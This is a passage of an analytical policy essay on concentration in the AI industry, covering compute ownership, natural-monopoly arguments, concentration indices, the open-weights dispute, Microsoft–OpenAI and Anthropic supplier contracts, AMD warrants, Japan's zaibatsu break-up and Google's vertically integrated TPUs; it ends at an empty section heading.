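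A chip shortage would slow the two companies' growth but might not reduce their share, because the customers with the most revenue can outbid the others. Epoch thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of a roughly 30 per cent rise in the hourly price of renting AI chips in early 2026.

Structural separation would do nothing about this, because a rule on ownership doesn't limit how much compute one customer may rent. It might even help the leading developers. If Google had to give up its models, its cloud business would no longer need to reserve chips for an in-house developer and could offer them to the highest bidder. Smaller developers could bid too, but against companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. A horizontal cap on the compute that any one party may use would address the problem directly.

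Renting leaves a developer exposed, at least for a while, if a supplier refuses to serve it. Project Rainier supplied roughly 40 per cent of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, and replacing that much in a tight market would take time. But Anthropic has been adding suppliers. In 2026 it signed a deal with CoreWeave, expanded its deals with Amazon and Google, and rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e that belonged to xAI, a competing developer now part of SpaceX. If even a competitor will rent to Anthropic, the third condition, that a refused party has nowhere else to go, looks hard to meet.

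### Whether the model layer is a natural monopoly

Suppose Congress separated every layer and the clouds served all comers. The model layer might still shrink to one or two companies if it is a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Formally, the cost *C* of supplying a quantity *Q* is lower for one company than for two that split it:

*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂), where *Q*₁ + *Q*₂ = *Q*

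Tejas Narechania made this case in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), before his paper with Sitaraman. Training a model has a large fixed cost, but answering a query is cheap, so the average cost of a query falls as customers arrive. Customers also generate data, which improves the model and attracts more customers. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra likewise find that economies of scale in compute, data and talent push the market towards concentration.

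Goldstein and Salib accept that training a model is expensive and answering queries is cheap, but they think the cost of training is small compared with the market. Their rough figures are $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to serve its users and more than $10 billion in revenue. One company would therefore spend $6 billion, while two companies splitting the customers would spend $7 billion between them. The second training run is wasteful, but both companies could still make a profit.

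That calculation leaves out most of the fixed cost. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development, and that in 2024 most of the research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Half of a $16 billion compute bill is $8 billion. If two companies each spent $8 billion on research and split another $8 billion of serving costs, they would spend $24 billion in total, compared with $16 billion for a single company. Duplicating the research creates a much stronger push towards monopoly, unless the second company can benefit from the first one's research without paying for it.

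Goldstein and Salib think it can. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained a better one, V3, for just over $5 million. V3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Critics pointed out that the $5 million excludes the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that anybody can now repeat the result for about the same price.

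They expect such fast followers to keep appearing, for two reasons. The cost of training a model to a given standard has been halving roughly every eight months. Capability also follows a power law, with each doubling of performance taking several orders of magnitude more compute, so a company with much less compute can come close to the leader. They compare this to a railway boom in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months, so that the first railway would have a monopoly only until somebody laid a second line for much less.

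They also reject the argument about customers' data. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Progress depends on designing good problems and virtual environments, and chat logs contribute very little. Customers can still help a leader stay ahead, though, because revenue from better models pays for the compute and engineers needed to build the next ones.

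The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* adds that a leading developer can stay ahead by using its models to help improve their successors, and by giving only selected customers access to its best models.

Even if the market did concentrate, Goldstein and Salib would not intervene for now. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who showed that innovation needs enough competition to force companies to improve and enough market power to let them profit from it. A leader that earns high profits for a few months before followers catch up is close to that balance. OECD figures suggest that customers are doing well. The number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80 per cent.

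Goldstein and Salib currently have the stronger argument about market power, but their own scenario for 2045 shows that this settles little about political power. In it, four AI companies have automated 6 per cent of the world economy. Each takes in $10 trillion a year, and although competition holds profit margins to about 1 per cent, the companies are still "immensely powerful".

### What concentration indices measure

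Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. If three companies hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, about 2.6 in this example. American agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

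Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to the whole AI supply chain, using data as of July 2026. The last column of the table converts each of his scores into an equivalent number of equal-sized companies.

| Layer | Basis of the index | Score | Equal-sized companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Usage on OpenRouter | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | Revenue | 1,410 | 7.1 |
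| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Market share | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC's share of about 90 per cent | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML's monopoly | about 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI focuses on the least concentrated layer. That may be fair for prices, but his score for models is a very poor measure of decisive capability. OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send queries to many companies' models, misses the questions that people type into ChatGPT or Claude directly. Chinese developers account for about 66 per cent of its traffic, probably because their cheap open-weight models suit the people who use such a service. Akimitsu also reports an index based on the number of frontier models each developer releases, which stood at about 490 in 2025. The index gives a developer's weakest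 qualifying model the same weight as its best.

Neither index includes internal deployment. Rowan, the invented developer with the secret model, has 3 per cent of the market, so it would add only 9 points to the usage index.

Compute is a better guide to what a developer could do in private, but the concentration score depends heavily on how the market is defined. If Epoch's five developers are the whole market, the score is about 2,200, which counts as highly concentrated. If the market is all 16 million H100e in operation, the same five contribute only about 325 points. If OpenAI and Anthropic reached 84 per cent of the world's compute and split it equally, they alone would contribute more than 3,500 points.

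Akimitsu's index by country gives more reason to worry about a coalition tied to a state. It rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first part of 2026, because American and Chinese organisations produce almost all frontier models. A government that controlled its own country's developers might face only one serious foreign rival, even if many companies competed at home.

### Whether a six-month lag is short enough

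A developer six months behind the leader protects customers from high prices because they can wait. A hospital that finds the newest model too expensive can use one that is six months behind and lose fairly little. But waiting doesn't help a government whose army has already lost control of its weapons. To protect against a decisive capability, the second developer has to catch up before the leader can turn its advantage into power.

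At the pace of early 2026, the leading developers' advantage was probably too small to let anyone seize power. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that open models had been about four months behind the best closed models since January, a gap comparable to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It is hard to see how anybody could take over a country with GPT-5.5 while the opposition had GPT-5. The plotters would still need weapons, soldiers or control of the army's computers, and the government would start with all of those.

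Faster progress would make the same lag more dangerous. If automated research made AI improve five times as fast, a six-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate, roughly the gap between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025). The follower companies in Goldstein and Salib's argument might not keep up at that speed, since they depend on training techniques spreading between companies. A leader whose AI systems invented new techniques could keep those techniques secret.

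The lag is also longer than it looks, because outsiders measure it from a model's release and developers hold some models back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. If a developer has held back its best model for four months, a follower six months behind the public frontier is ten months behind that developer. The follower also can't study or imitate a model it hasn't seen.

Two developers with equally good models can still have unequal capability, because one with ten times the compute can run ten times as many copies. Those copies could search for weaknesses in military software or plan a propaganda campaign. The power law keeps followers close on average, but a small difference matters a great deal if the leader's model is barely able to break into a weapons system and the follower's model can't quite find and repair the flaw.

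Defenders have some advantages that offset this. They can disconnect vulnerable systems or cut the power to a data centre, and a somewhat weaker model may still be good enough to audit the leader's models for secret loyalties. But those defences work only if somebody knows there is a threat, and people can't tell from a follower's published model what the leader has in private.

### Amodei and Sacks on open weights

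In August 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, argued publicly about whether AI concentrates power and what would disperse it. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) traces the argument to a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. On the podcast, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense".

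Amodei replied on X on 15 August that AI "structurally" tends to concentrate power, whatever the regulations, because of scaling laws, the pattern that more compute produces better models. He wrote that open weights help a little but are "nowhere near a sufficient solution", because they shift power towards whoever has the most compute and chips. He thought those were roughly the frontier developers, and perhaps hardware companies. He preferred rules that test and constrain the leading developers while exempting smaller ones.

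Sacks answered two days later. According to Kahn, he wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks's side thought it was "too powerful to centralize". He said that an approval agency, a "DMV for AI", would create queues and handicap the United States against China. *分散还是集中* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that he also invoked the economist George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks accused Anthropic of doing this by hiring former Biden officials and funding a large lobbying operation.

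Each side's position on open weights matches its commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Microsoft and Nvidia, which signed a letter in July supporting open weights, sell the cloud services and chips on which open models run. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google signed later and that Anthropic did not. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei denied ever having wanted a ban.

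Sacks's argument depends on competition continuing. A year earlier he had written that five American companies were competing vigorously and had avoided "a monopolistic outcome that vests all power and control in a single entity", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He added that this could change. He is right that an approval agency could itself centralise power, as the charter proposal shows. But he offers no remedy if the leading developers buy up most of the compute, and Epoch's illustration suggests they could do so within a few years while still competing fiercely with each other.

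Epoch's estimates mostly support Amodei on open weights. If a developer published the world's best model tomorrow, OpenAI would have about 11 per cent of the world's compute to run copies of it, while a university with 1,000 H100s would have about 0.006 per cent. Publication would still help, because auditors and rivals could study what the model can do. But that benefit depends on developers releasing their best models promptly, and Amodei's proposals might lengthen the delay. He wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one), which is one way followers catch up.

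Amodei's account of who would gain needs a correction, though, because the frontier developers that rent their compute could lose it when their contracts ended, while the five largest owners hold 71 per cent of the world's supply. If a frontier model were free, those owners would no longer need a developer. This creates a loophole in structural separation. If Congress forced Google to sell Gemini, Google could download an open model of similar quality the next day and run it across its own data centres. To close the loophole, a law would have to restrict which models an infrastructure company may use, including those its engineers write code with, as well as which developers it may own.

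## Microsoft and OpenAI: control through contracts and shareholdings

A cloud company barred from owning a model developer could still license a closed model. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032. It has never owned most of OpenAI or had a vote on its board, yet for years OpenAI could run its models only in Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Contracts gave Microsoft much of what a merger would have given it, and a rule about ownership would not affect most of those contracts.

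### Seven years of revisions

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. It invested again in 2021, and much more in January 2023. When OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. The threat was credible because Microsoft already had the chips and the rights to much of OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued their work there. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal. Britain's competition authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had "material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it.

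Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied this partnership, along with Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025). They found that the cloud companies gained influence through shares in the developers and claims on their revenue. Some also had rights to be consulted, to approve certain decisions or to be the exclusive supplier. Developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud, and the cloud companies received technical and financial information that their rivals couldn't get. The staff worried that developers would find it hard to switch clouds and that other companies would be short of compute and engineers. These concerns are about market power, but the same terms also help show which company could block the other's decisions.

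The terms began to change within days. Microsoft (2025) announced on 21 January that its exclusivity over new capacity had become a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could get new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. Microsoft also said it had "approved" OpenAI's building more capacity of its own, mainly for research and training. Needing a supplier's approval to build a data centre limits a developer's independence, regardless of who owns its shares.

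OpenAI then wanted to restructure its for-profit business to raise more money, but it needed Microsoft's agreement. The two companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and a full agreement in October. OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's resulting stake at about $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.

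The October agreement also changed what would happen if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work. Previously, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board could declare AGI by itself, and Microsoft risked losing access to later models. Microsoft also could not use OpenAI's research to build AGI itself. Under the new terms, an independent panel would have to verify any declaration, and Microsoft could pursue AGI alone. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology for this before AGI was declared, it would face limits on compute, in effect a small private version of a horizontal cap.

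In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that their own terms had not changed. Azure was still the only host for "stateless" requests to OpenAI's models, in which the model keeps no memory of earlier requests. Windows Central described a report that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon over this exclusivity. Microsoft gave up the exclusivity in April.

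| Date | Where OpenAI could run | Microsoft's licence | Revenue share | Microsoft's stake and consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | Azure only | OpenAI's technology, for Microsoft's products | Both ways | Investor; exclusivity made its consent necessary for other clouds |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere if Microsoft declined new capacity; API (access for other companies' software) on Azure only | Models and infrastructure, to 2030 | Both ways, to 2030 | Investor; approved OpenAI's own capacity |
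| October 2025 | First refusal ended; API on Azure only until AGI | Models and products, to 2032, exclusive until AGI; research to 2030 or AGI | Until the panel verified AGI | About 27 per cent; supported the restructuring |
| February 2026 | No change | Still exclusive | Also covered sales through other clouds | No change announced |
| April 2026 | Any cloud; products normally ship first on Azure | Models and products, to 2032, non-exclusive | OpenAI pays Microsoft, to 2030, up to a cap | "Major shareholder", no percentage given |

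The April terms (Microsoft, 2026) are the current ones. They partly reflect deals OpenAI already had with Amazon and Google, as Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Business Today (2026), citing The Information, puts the cap on those payments at $38 billion. OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion in revenue, which PitchBook (2026) expects around 2028 in *An Eye on OpenAI*.

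Under the October agreement, Microsoft's research rights covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal use, so an outside company had some claim to technology that customers never see. But the rights would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI, and a hidden model would be most worrying once AGI had been reached. The April statement mentions neither the research rights nor the panel.

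### Suppliers that finance their customers

Amazon and Google have similar arrangements with Anthropic, which have grown since FTC staff examined them. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Anthropic can leave those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach.

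Suppliers also fund developers. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. Google will provide up to $20 billion, subject to conditions on compute agreements and revenue. A supplier that can withhold the next payment has influence over a developer that needs the money, even without voting rights.

Amazon would own 14.7 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 per cent after Anthropic's planned stock market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that strategic partners mainly hold a class of share that normally carries no vote. A company owned by the seven co-founders would have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic would elect most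 of the directors. If a law forced Amazon and Google to sell their shares, the founders and the trust would still control Anthropic.

Nvidia planned to tie its investment in OpenAI to purchases of its chips. In September 2025 it announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI deployed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, an average of up to $10 billion per gigawatt. In February 2026 it instead invested $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round.

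#### How AMD's warrants work

AMD, a smaller rival to Nvidia, is rewarding OpenAI with shares for buying its chips. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI could buy all of them for $1.6 million, but only as they vest (become available). The first batch vests when AMD has delivered one gigawatt of its MI450 chips. The last vests only when OpenAI has bought six gigawatts, directly or through other companies. Vesting also depends on AMD's share price passing a series of thresholds that rise to $600, and on OpenAI meeting technical and commercial milestones.

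*AMD Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion In Stock* (Scott, 2026) valued the 160 million shares at about $72.6 billion in November 2026, or $454 each. OpenAI could not have collected all of them at the time, because the share price was below the last threshold. If the shares vested evenly, OpenAI would receive 26.7 million of them, worth $12.1 billion, for each gigawatt. If a gigawatt of chips costs $25 billion, the shares would repay nearly half the price.

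The effect on a later decision is stronger. Suppose that OpenAI has bought five gigawatts, AMD's shares have reached $600, and Nvidia offers a better price for the sixth. If OpenAI switches, it loses the last 26.7 million shares:

26.7 million × $600 ≈ $16 billion

Nvidia would have to undercut AMD by more than $16 billion to win the order. OpenAI would also own about 133 million AMD shares by then, so it would lose another $1.3 billion if news of the lost order lowered the share price by $10. AMD would have one of its largest customers as a shareholder and a strong reason to keep supplying it when chips were scarce. Each company would lose a lot by leaving the deal, although neither would control the other.

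AMD has given Meta a warrant of the same size, according to a filing republished by Boardroom Alpha. If both customers exercised their warrants in full, they would together own about a sixth of AMD, according to Colliander (2026), *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*. AMD recorded a non-cash cost of $1.1 billion for the two warrants in the third quarter of 2026, as deliveries began. It has also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and supply it with two gigawatts of chips, according to James (2026), *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*. AMD therefore has financial ties to three competing developers.

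Independent clouds can also become part of these arrangements. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to take 457 megawatts of AMD capacity over six years from TensorWave, a cloud company, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). If those chips count towards the warrant, they will supply almost 8 per cent of the six gigawatts.

### Control and dependence

The table separates the main terms that give one company control, meaning it can decide or block what another does, from those that only create dependence by making the relationship expensive to end. It also compares a simple ban on common ownership with the charter framework, which would additionally forbid shareholdings, shared directors and exclusive bundling deals between chartered companies.

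| Term | Example | Effect | Would an ownership ban reach it? | Would the charter framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large voting stake | A controlling shareholder | Control | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusivity, first refusal and consent | Azure's former rights over OpenAI | Control over where a developer can work | No | Probably, if the bill treated them as exclusive bundling |
| Licence to run models | Microsoft's, to 2032 | Control over the use of copies, though not over OpenAI | No | Unclear |
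| Non-voting or small stake | Amazon and Google in Anthropic | Mostly dependence | Only if the threshold were low | Yes |
| Warrant | OpenAI's right to buy AMD shares | Dependence | Probably not | Yes, if the bill counted warrants as shares |
| Minimum spending | Anthropic's cloud commitments | Dependence | No | No, unless exclusive |
| Revenue share | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Dependence | No | No |
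| Supplier's loan | Broadcom's finance for Anthropic's chip rent | Dependence | No | No |

It is unclear whether Microsoft's stake gives it control of OpenAI. About 27 per cent of an ordinary company might be enough, but a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. A strict ownership ban would force Microsoft to sell its stake but leave it with the licence, which matters more. Open models create the same loophole. A bill could narrow it by letting a cloud company host a model for customers but limiting the company's use of the model for its own research. Inspectors would find compliance with that limit much harder to check than a list of shareholders.

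The companies' dependence on each other creates a different problem, because it makes refusal expensive. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in a single quarter, almost 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue. If Microsoft's executives suspected that OpenAI's were planning something illegal, they would have to risk that income to act on the suspicion. OpenAI also depends on Microsoft. It has told investors that Microsoft provides "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*.

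Separation could weaken the supplier's position. Microsoft can fall back on Windows and Office, but an infrastructure company that Congress had barred from other businesses could not. Going by the estimate in Corden's *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026), Microsoft's AI business would be in serious trouble without OpenAI. An independent cloud company with one huge customer might be afraid to refuse that customer anything, even though they had separate owners.

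Loosening the contracts has also weakened Microsoft's veto. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to use only Azure, so it would have had no ready alternative if Microsoft had refused. By late 2026 it could use several cloud providers. The exclusivity that bothered the FTC staff had therefore strengthened Microsoft's veto. Even then, the veto was a weak safeguard, because Microsoft was also a large shareholder that stood to gain from whatever OpenAI built.

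The partnerships now overlap more than they did when the FTC staff wrote. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic in one quarter, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). Amazon, long Anthropic's main backer, now owns about 5 per cent of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Each cloud company therefore has a stake in both of the leading specialist developers. This gives them less reason to favour one developer over the other, but it also leaves fewer large suppliers independent of either.

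Regulators would struggle even to list these ties. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named the relationship in only four cases. Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion, does not appear in Anthropic's prospectus. Companies can legally leave out partners they consider immaterial, so these omissions aren't evidence of concealment, but a regulator enforcing the charter framework would need to see the contracts.

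### Contracts that pay for newcomers

Defenders of these deals can point out that the deals created much of the competition that separation is meant to protect. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, by Zinner's account. A year later it spent 55 per cent of its revenue, which was $16.3 billion. Anthropic needed outside money to cover the shortfall in the meantime, and a cloud company that expected to earn the money back in cloud fees was a natural source. Without such backers, the companies best able to build frontier models would have been those with large profits from other businesses, such as Google and Meta.

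Long contracts also help pay for hardware. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic instead of cash rent for chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic can't spend the money on anything else, and the interest accumulates instead of falling due each quarter. An ordinary bank might have refused to lend that much to such a young company. Similarly, AMD's warrants may give developers a serious alternative to Nvidia, and such an alternative would do more for competition in chips than a ban on shareholdings.

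This is a strong argument against banning every investment by a supplier, and the history of the Microsoft partnership supports it. OpenAI accepted exclusivity when it was small and negotiated its way out as it grew. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI are looser still, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. Those terms would let a supplier stop serving a customer lawfully and fairly quickly.

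The argument is weaker for companies that are no longer newcomers. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tens of billions of dollars from investors that sold no compute. A law could allow suppliers to finance small developers but require the suppliers to sell their stakes and give up exclusive rights once a developer reached a certain size. OpenAI's next competitor would then have the same help OpenAI had, but at the start it would still have to accept whatever terms a much richer cloud company demanded.

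### Breaking up Japan's zaibatsu

The Allied occupation of Japan made the best-known attempt to disperse political power by breaking up companies. The zaibatsu were family-controlled groups with banks, mines, factories and trading companies under a holding company. By 1945 the four largest, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, controlled about a quarter of the capital of Japan's companies. American planners believed that this concentration had helped the militarists. In 1946 an American mission under the economist Corwin Edwards argued that, whether or not particular owners had wanted war, the system had favoured aggression by holding down wages and leaving no strong middle class to resist the army.

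The occupation took the families' shares and sold them to the public, with priority for employees. It dissolved the main holding companies, removed many senior executives and split the Mitsui and Mitsubishi trading companies into more than a hundred companies each. A 1947 law banned holding companies and tightly restricted companies' ownership of one another's shares. The programme slowed as the Cold War made Japan's recovery more urgent. Officials listed 325 companies for possible division but reorganised fewer than 20, and they did not break up the big banks.

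Japan relaxed the limits on shareholdings in 1949 and again in 1953. Former members of the same groups bought small stakes in one another, partly to keep out hostile buyers, and their presidents began to meet regularly. Mitsubishi's trading company came back together in 1954 and Mitsui's in 1959.

The regrouping did not restore the zaibatsu. Eleanor Hadley, an economist who had worked on the programme, argued in *Antitrust in Japan* (1970) that the new groups were much looser than the old ones. The families had lost control for good, no holding company gave orders, and many industries had become more competitive. Yoshiro Miwa and Mark Ramseyer go further in *The Fable of the Keiretsu* (2006), arguing that the post-war groups scarcely functioned as groups at all. On either view, small cross-shareholdings were a poor substitute for a controlling owner. This suggests that a separation rule could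 do some good even if companies later rebuilt part of what it removed.

The political result is harder to attribute to the break-up. Japan remained a democracy, but the occupation had also abolished the armed forces, legalised trade unions, redistributed farmland and imposed a new constitution. Army officers, not the zaibatsu, had led the seizure of power in the 1930s, and they did so without owning the companies. Nationalists murdered the head of Mitsui, Dan Takuma, in 1932. If the army's suppliers had had separate owners, the army might have found it easier to play them off against one another, or more of them might have had a chance to refuse. We can't tell from Japan's history which would have happened, but it shows that a state's armed forces can dominate a country without owning its industry.

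## Google: one company with chips, cloud, models and billions of users

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), installs them in its own data centres and trains its Gemini models on them. It delivers Gemini through Search, the Android phone system, the Chrome browser and Workspace, its office software. OpenAI and Anthropic use contracts to get most of what Google owns. Structural separation would change Google more than it would change any other company.

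Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is nearly five times the share of all Chinese companies combined, which was just over 5 per cent according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. TPUs provide around three-quarters of Google's compute, while the other big cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Google's TPUs therefore provide nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute.

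Google uses less than half of its compute for Gemini. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which serves outside customers such as Anthropic as well as businesses that pay for Gemini. Some of the rest runs systems such as YouTube's recommendations. Google had perhaps 4 million H100e in operation, and Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, used about 1.6 million of them.

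### A developer that no cloud company can refuse

A cloud company could in principle cut off OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute, but DeepMind gets its compute from its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of the shareholder votes in 2025.

If Google's leaders wanted far more compute for a secret project, they could take chips from cloud customers and other products, which would raise DeepMind's supply from 1.6 million H100e towards 4 million. This would also reduce the compute of Anthropic, one of the few developers that might be able to work out what Google was building. Customers would notice within minutes and could sue, but a court might take months to act.

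An independent cloud company would have good commercial reasons to refuse a demand for 2.4 million H100e at other customers' expense. The demand would look suspicious even to a company that didn't understand Gemini, and no other supplier could provide that much at short notice. Separation would therefore create a real veto at Google, which it wouldn't do at developers that already rent their compute. But the veto would only stop a sudden expansion. If a plot needed no more compute than DeepMind already uses, the cloud company would probably take it for ordinary work.

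### What designing chips and models together gains

This benefit comes with a loss of efficiency. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers and moving those numbers around. Chip designers who know what the tables will look like can leave out circuits that the network doesn't need.

They can start with the number format. Google's researchers found that networks train well with imprecise numbers, as long as the format can hold very large and very small ones. They devised a 16-bit format, bfloat16, that spends 8 bits on a number's size and 7 on its digits, where the standard 16-bit format spends 5 and 10. The area of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, counting one that the format leaves implicit:

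- 32-bit: 24² = 576
- standard 16-bit: 11² = 121
- bfloat16: 8² = 64

A bfloat16 multiplier is about half the size of a standard 16-bit one and a ninth the size of a 32-bit one, so a chip can hold many more of them.

Those multipliers sit idle while they wait for data. The first TPU passed numbers through a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, so the chip could read each number once and use it many times. Slow memory still limited four of the six applications Google tested on the chip. Google gave the next generation much faster memory.

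A frontier model is too large for one chip, so engineers split it across thousands. How they split it determines which chips exchange the most data. Google's fourth-generation TPU system connects up to 4,096 chips through optical switches, and operators can rearrange the connections to suit a particular model or bypass a broken machine.

A compiler translates a model's code into instructions for the chip. An ordinary processor has circuits that guess which data a program will need next. TPUs lack most of these circuits because the compiler plans the movement of data in advance. The engineers who write the compiler therefore need to understand both the chip and the models.

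Gemini can now also improve the hardware and software it runs on. In 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Gemini, had sped up one important routine by 23 per cent, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. A cloud customer could have found a faster routine in its own code, but only the owner of the data centres could have changed how they schedule jobs.

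#### Measured gains

Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google published the first detailed results in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017). Their chip, the TPU, ran Google's neural networks about 15 to 30 times faster than an Nvidia graphics chip and an Intel processor of the time. Nvidia objected that Google had chosen an old graphics chip, and said a newer one could handle about twice as many queries per second as the TPU.

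Google's advantage later became much smaller. Jouppi and colleagues reported in 2023 that the fourth-generation TPU was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 in systems of similar size, and that the A100 used 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power. Nvidia had started designing for AI too, and the A100 supported bfloat16. The largest gain they reported came from circuits for recommendation models. These circuits took up about 5 per cent of the chip and made those models 5 to 7 times faster. Google runs an enormous number of recommendations, so it had more reason than most chip suppliers to include them.

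Results were similar on MLPerf, a set of standard tests in which competing companies review one another's results. The fourth-generation TPU was 15 per cent faster than the A100 at training a language model and 67 per cent faster at training an image classifier. Harvard researchers Yu Wang, Gu-Yeon Wei and David Brooks found in 2019 that earlier TPUs did best on large, regular jobs, while Nvidia's chips were better at small batches and irregular calculations.

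None of these tests measures what Google saves by not paying a supplier's profit margin. An invented example separates that saving from the difference in chip performance. A supplier sells a chip for $30,000 that does 100 units of work an hour, while Google's own chip costs it $12,000 and does 120 units.

| | Cost of the chip | Work per hour | Cost per unit of hourly work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's chip | $30,000 | 100 | $300 |
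| Google's design at the supplier's price | $30,000 | 120 | $250 |
| Google's design at Google's cost | $12,000 | 120 | $100 |

Joint design saves $50 per unit, and the lower price saves another $150. An economist would treat most of the $150 as a transfer from the supplier's shareholders to Google's. The transfer matters for political power because it lets Google buy two and a half times as many chips for the same money. If separation forced Gemini's owner to pay a normal margin, Google's customers would bear a cost, but Gemini would also lose one of its advantages over its rivals.

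### How much of the gain needs common ownership

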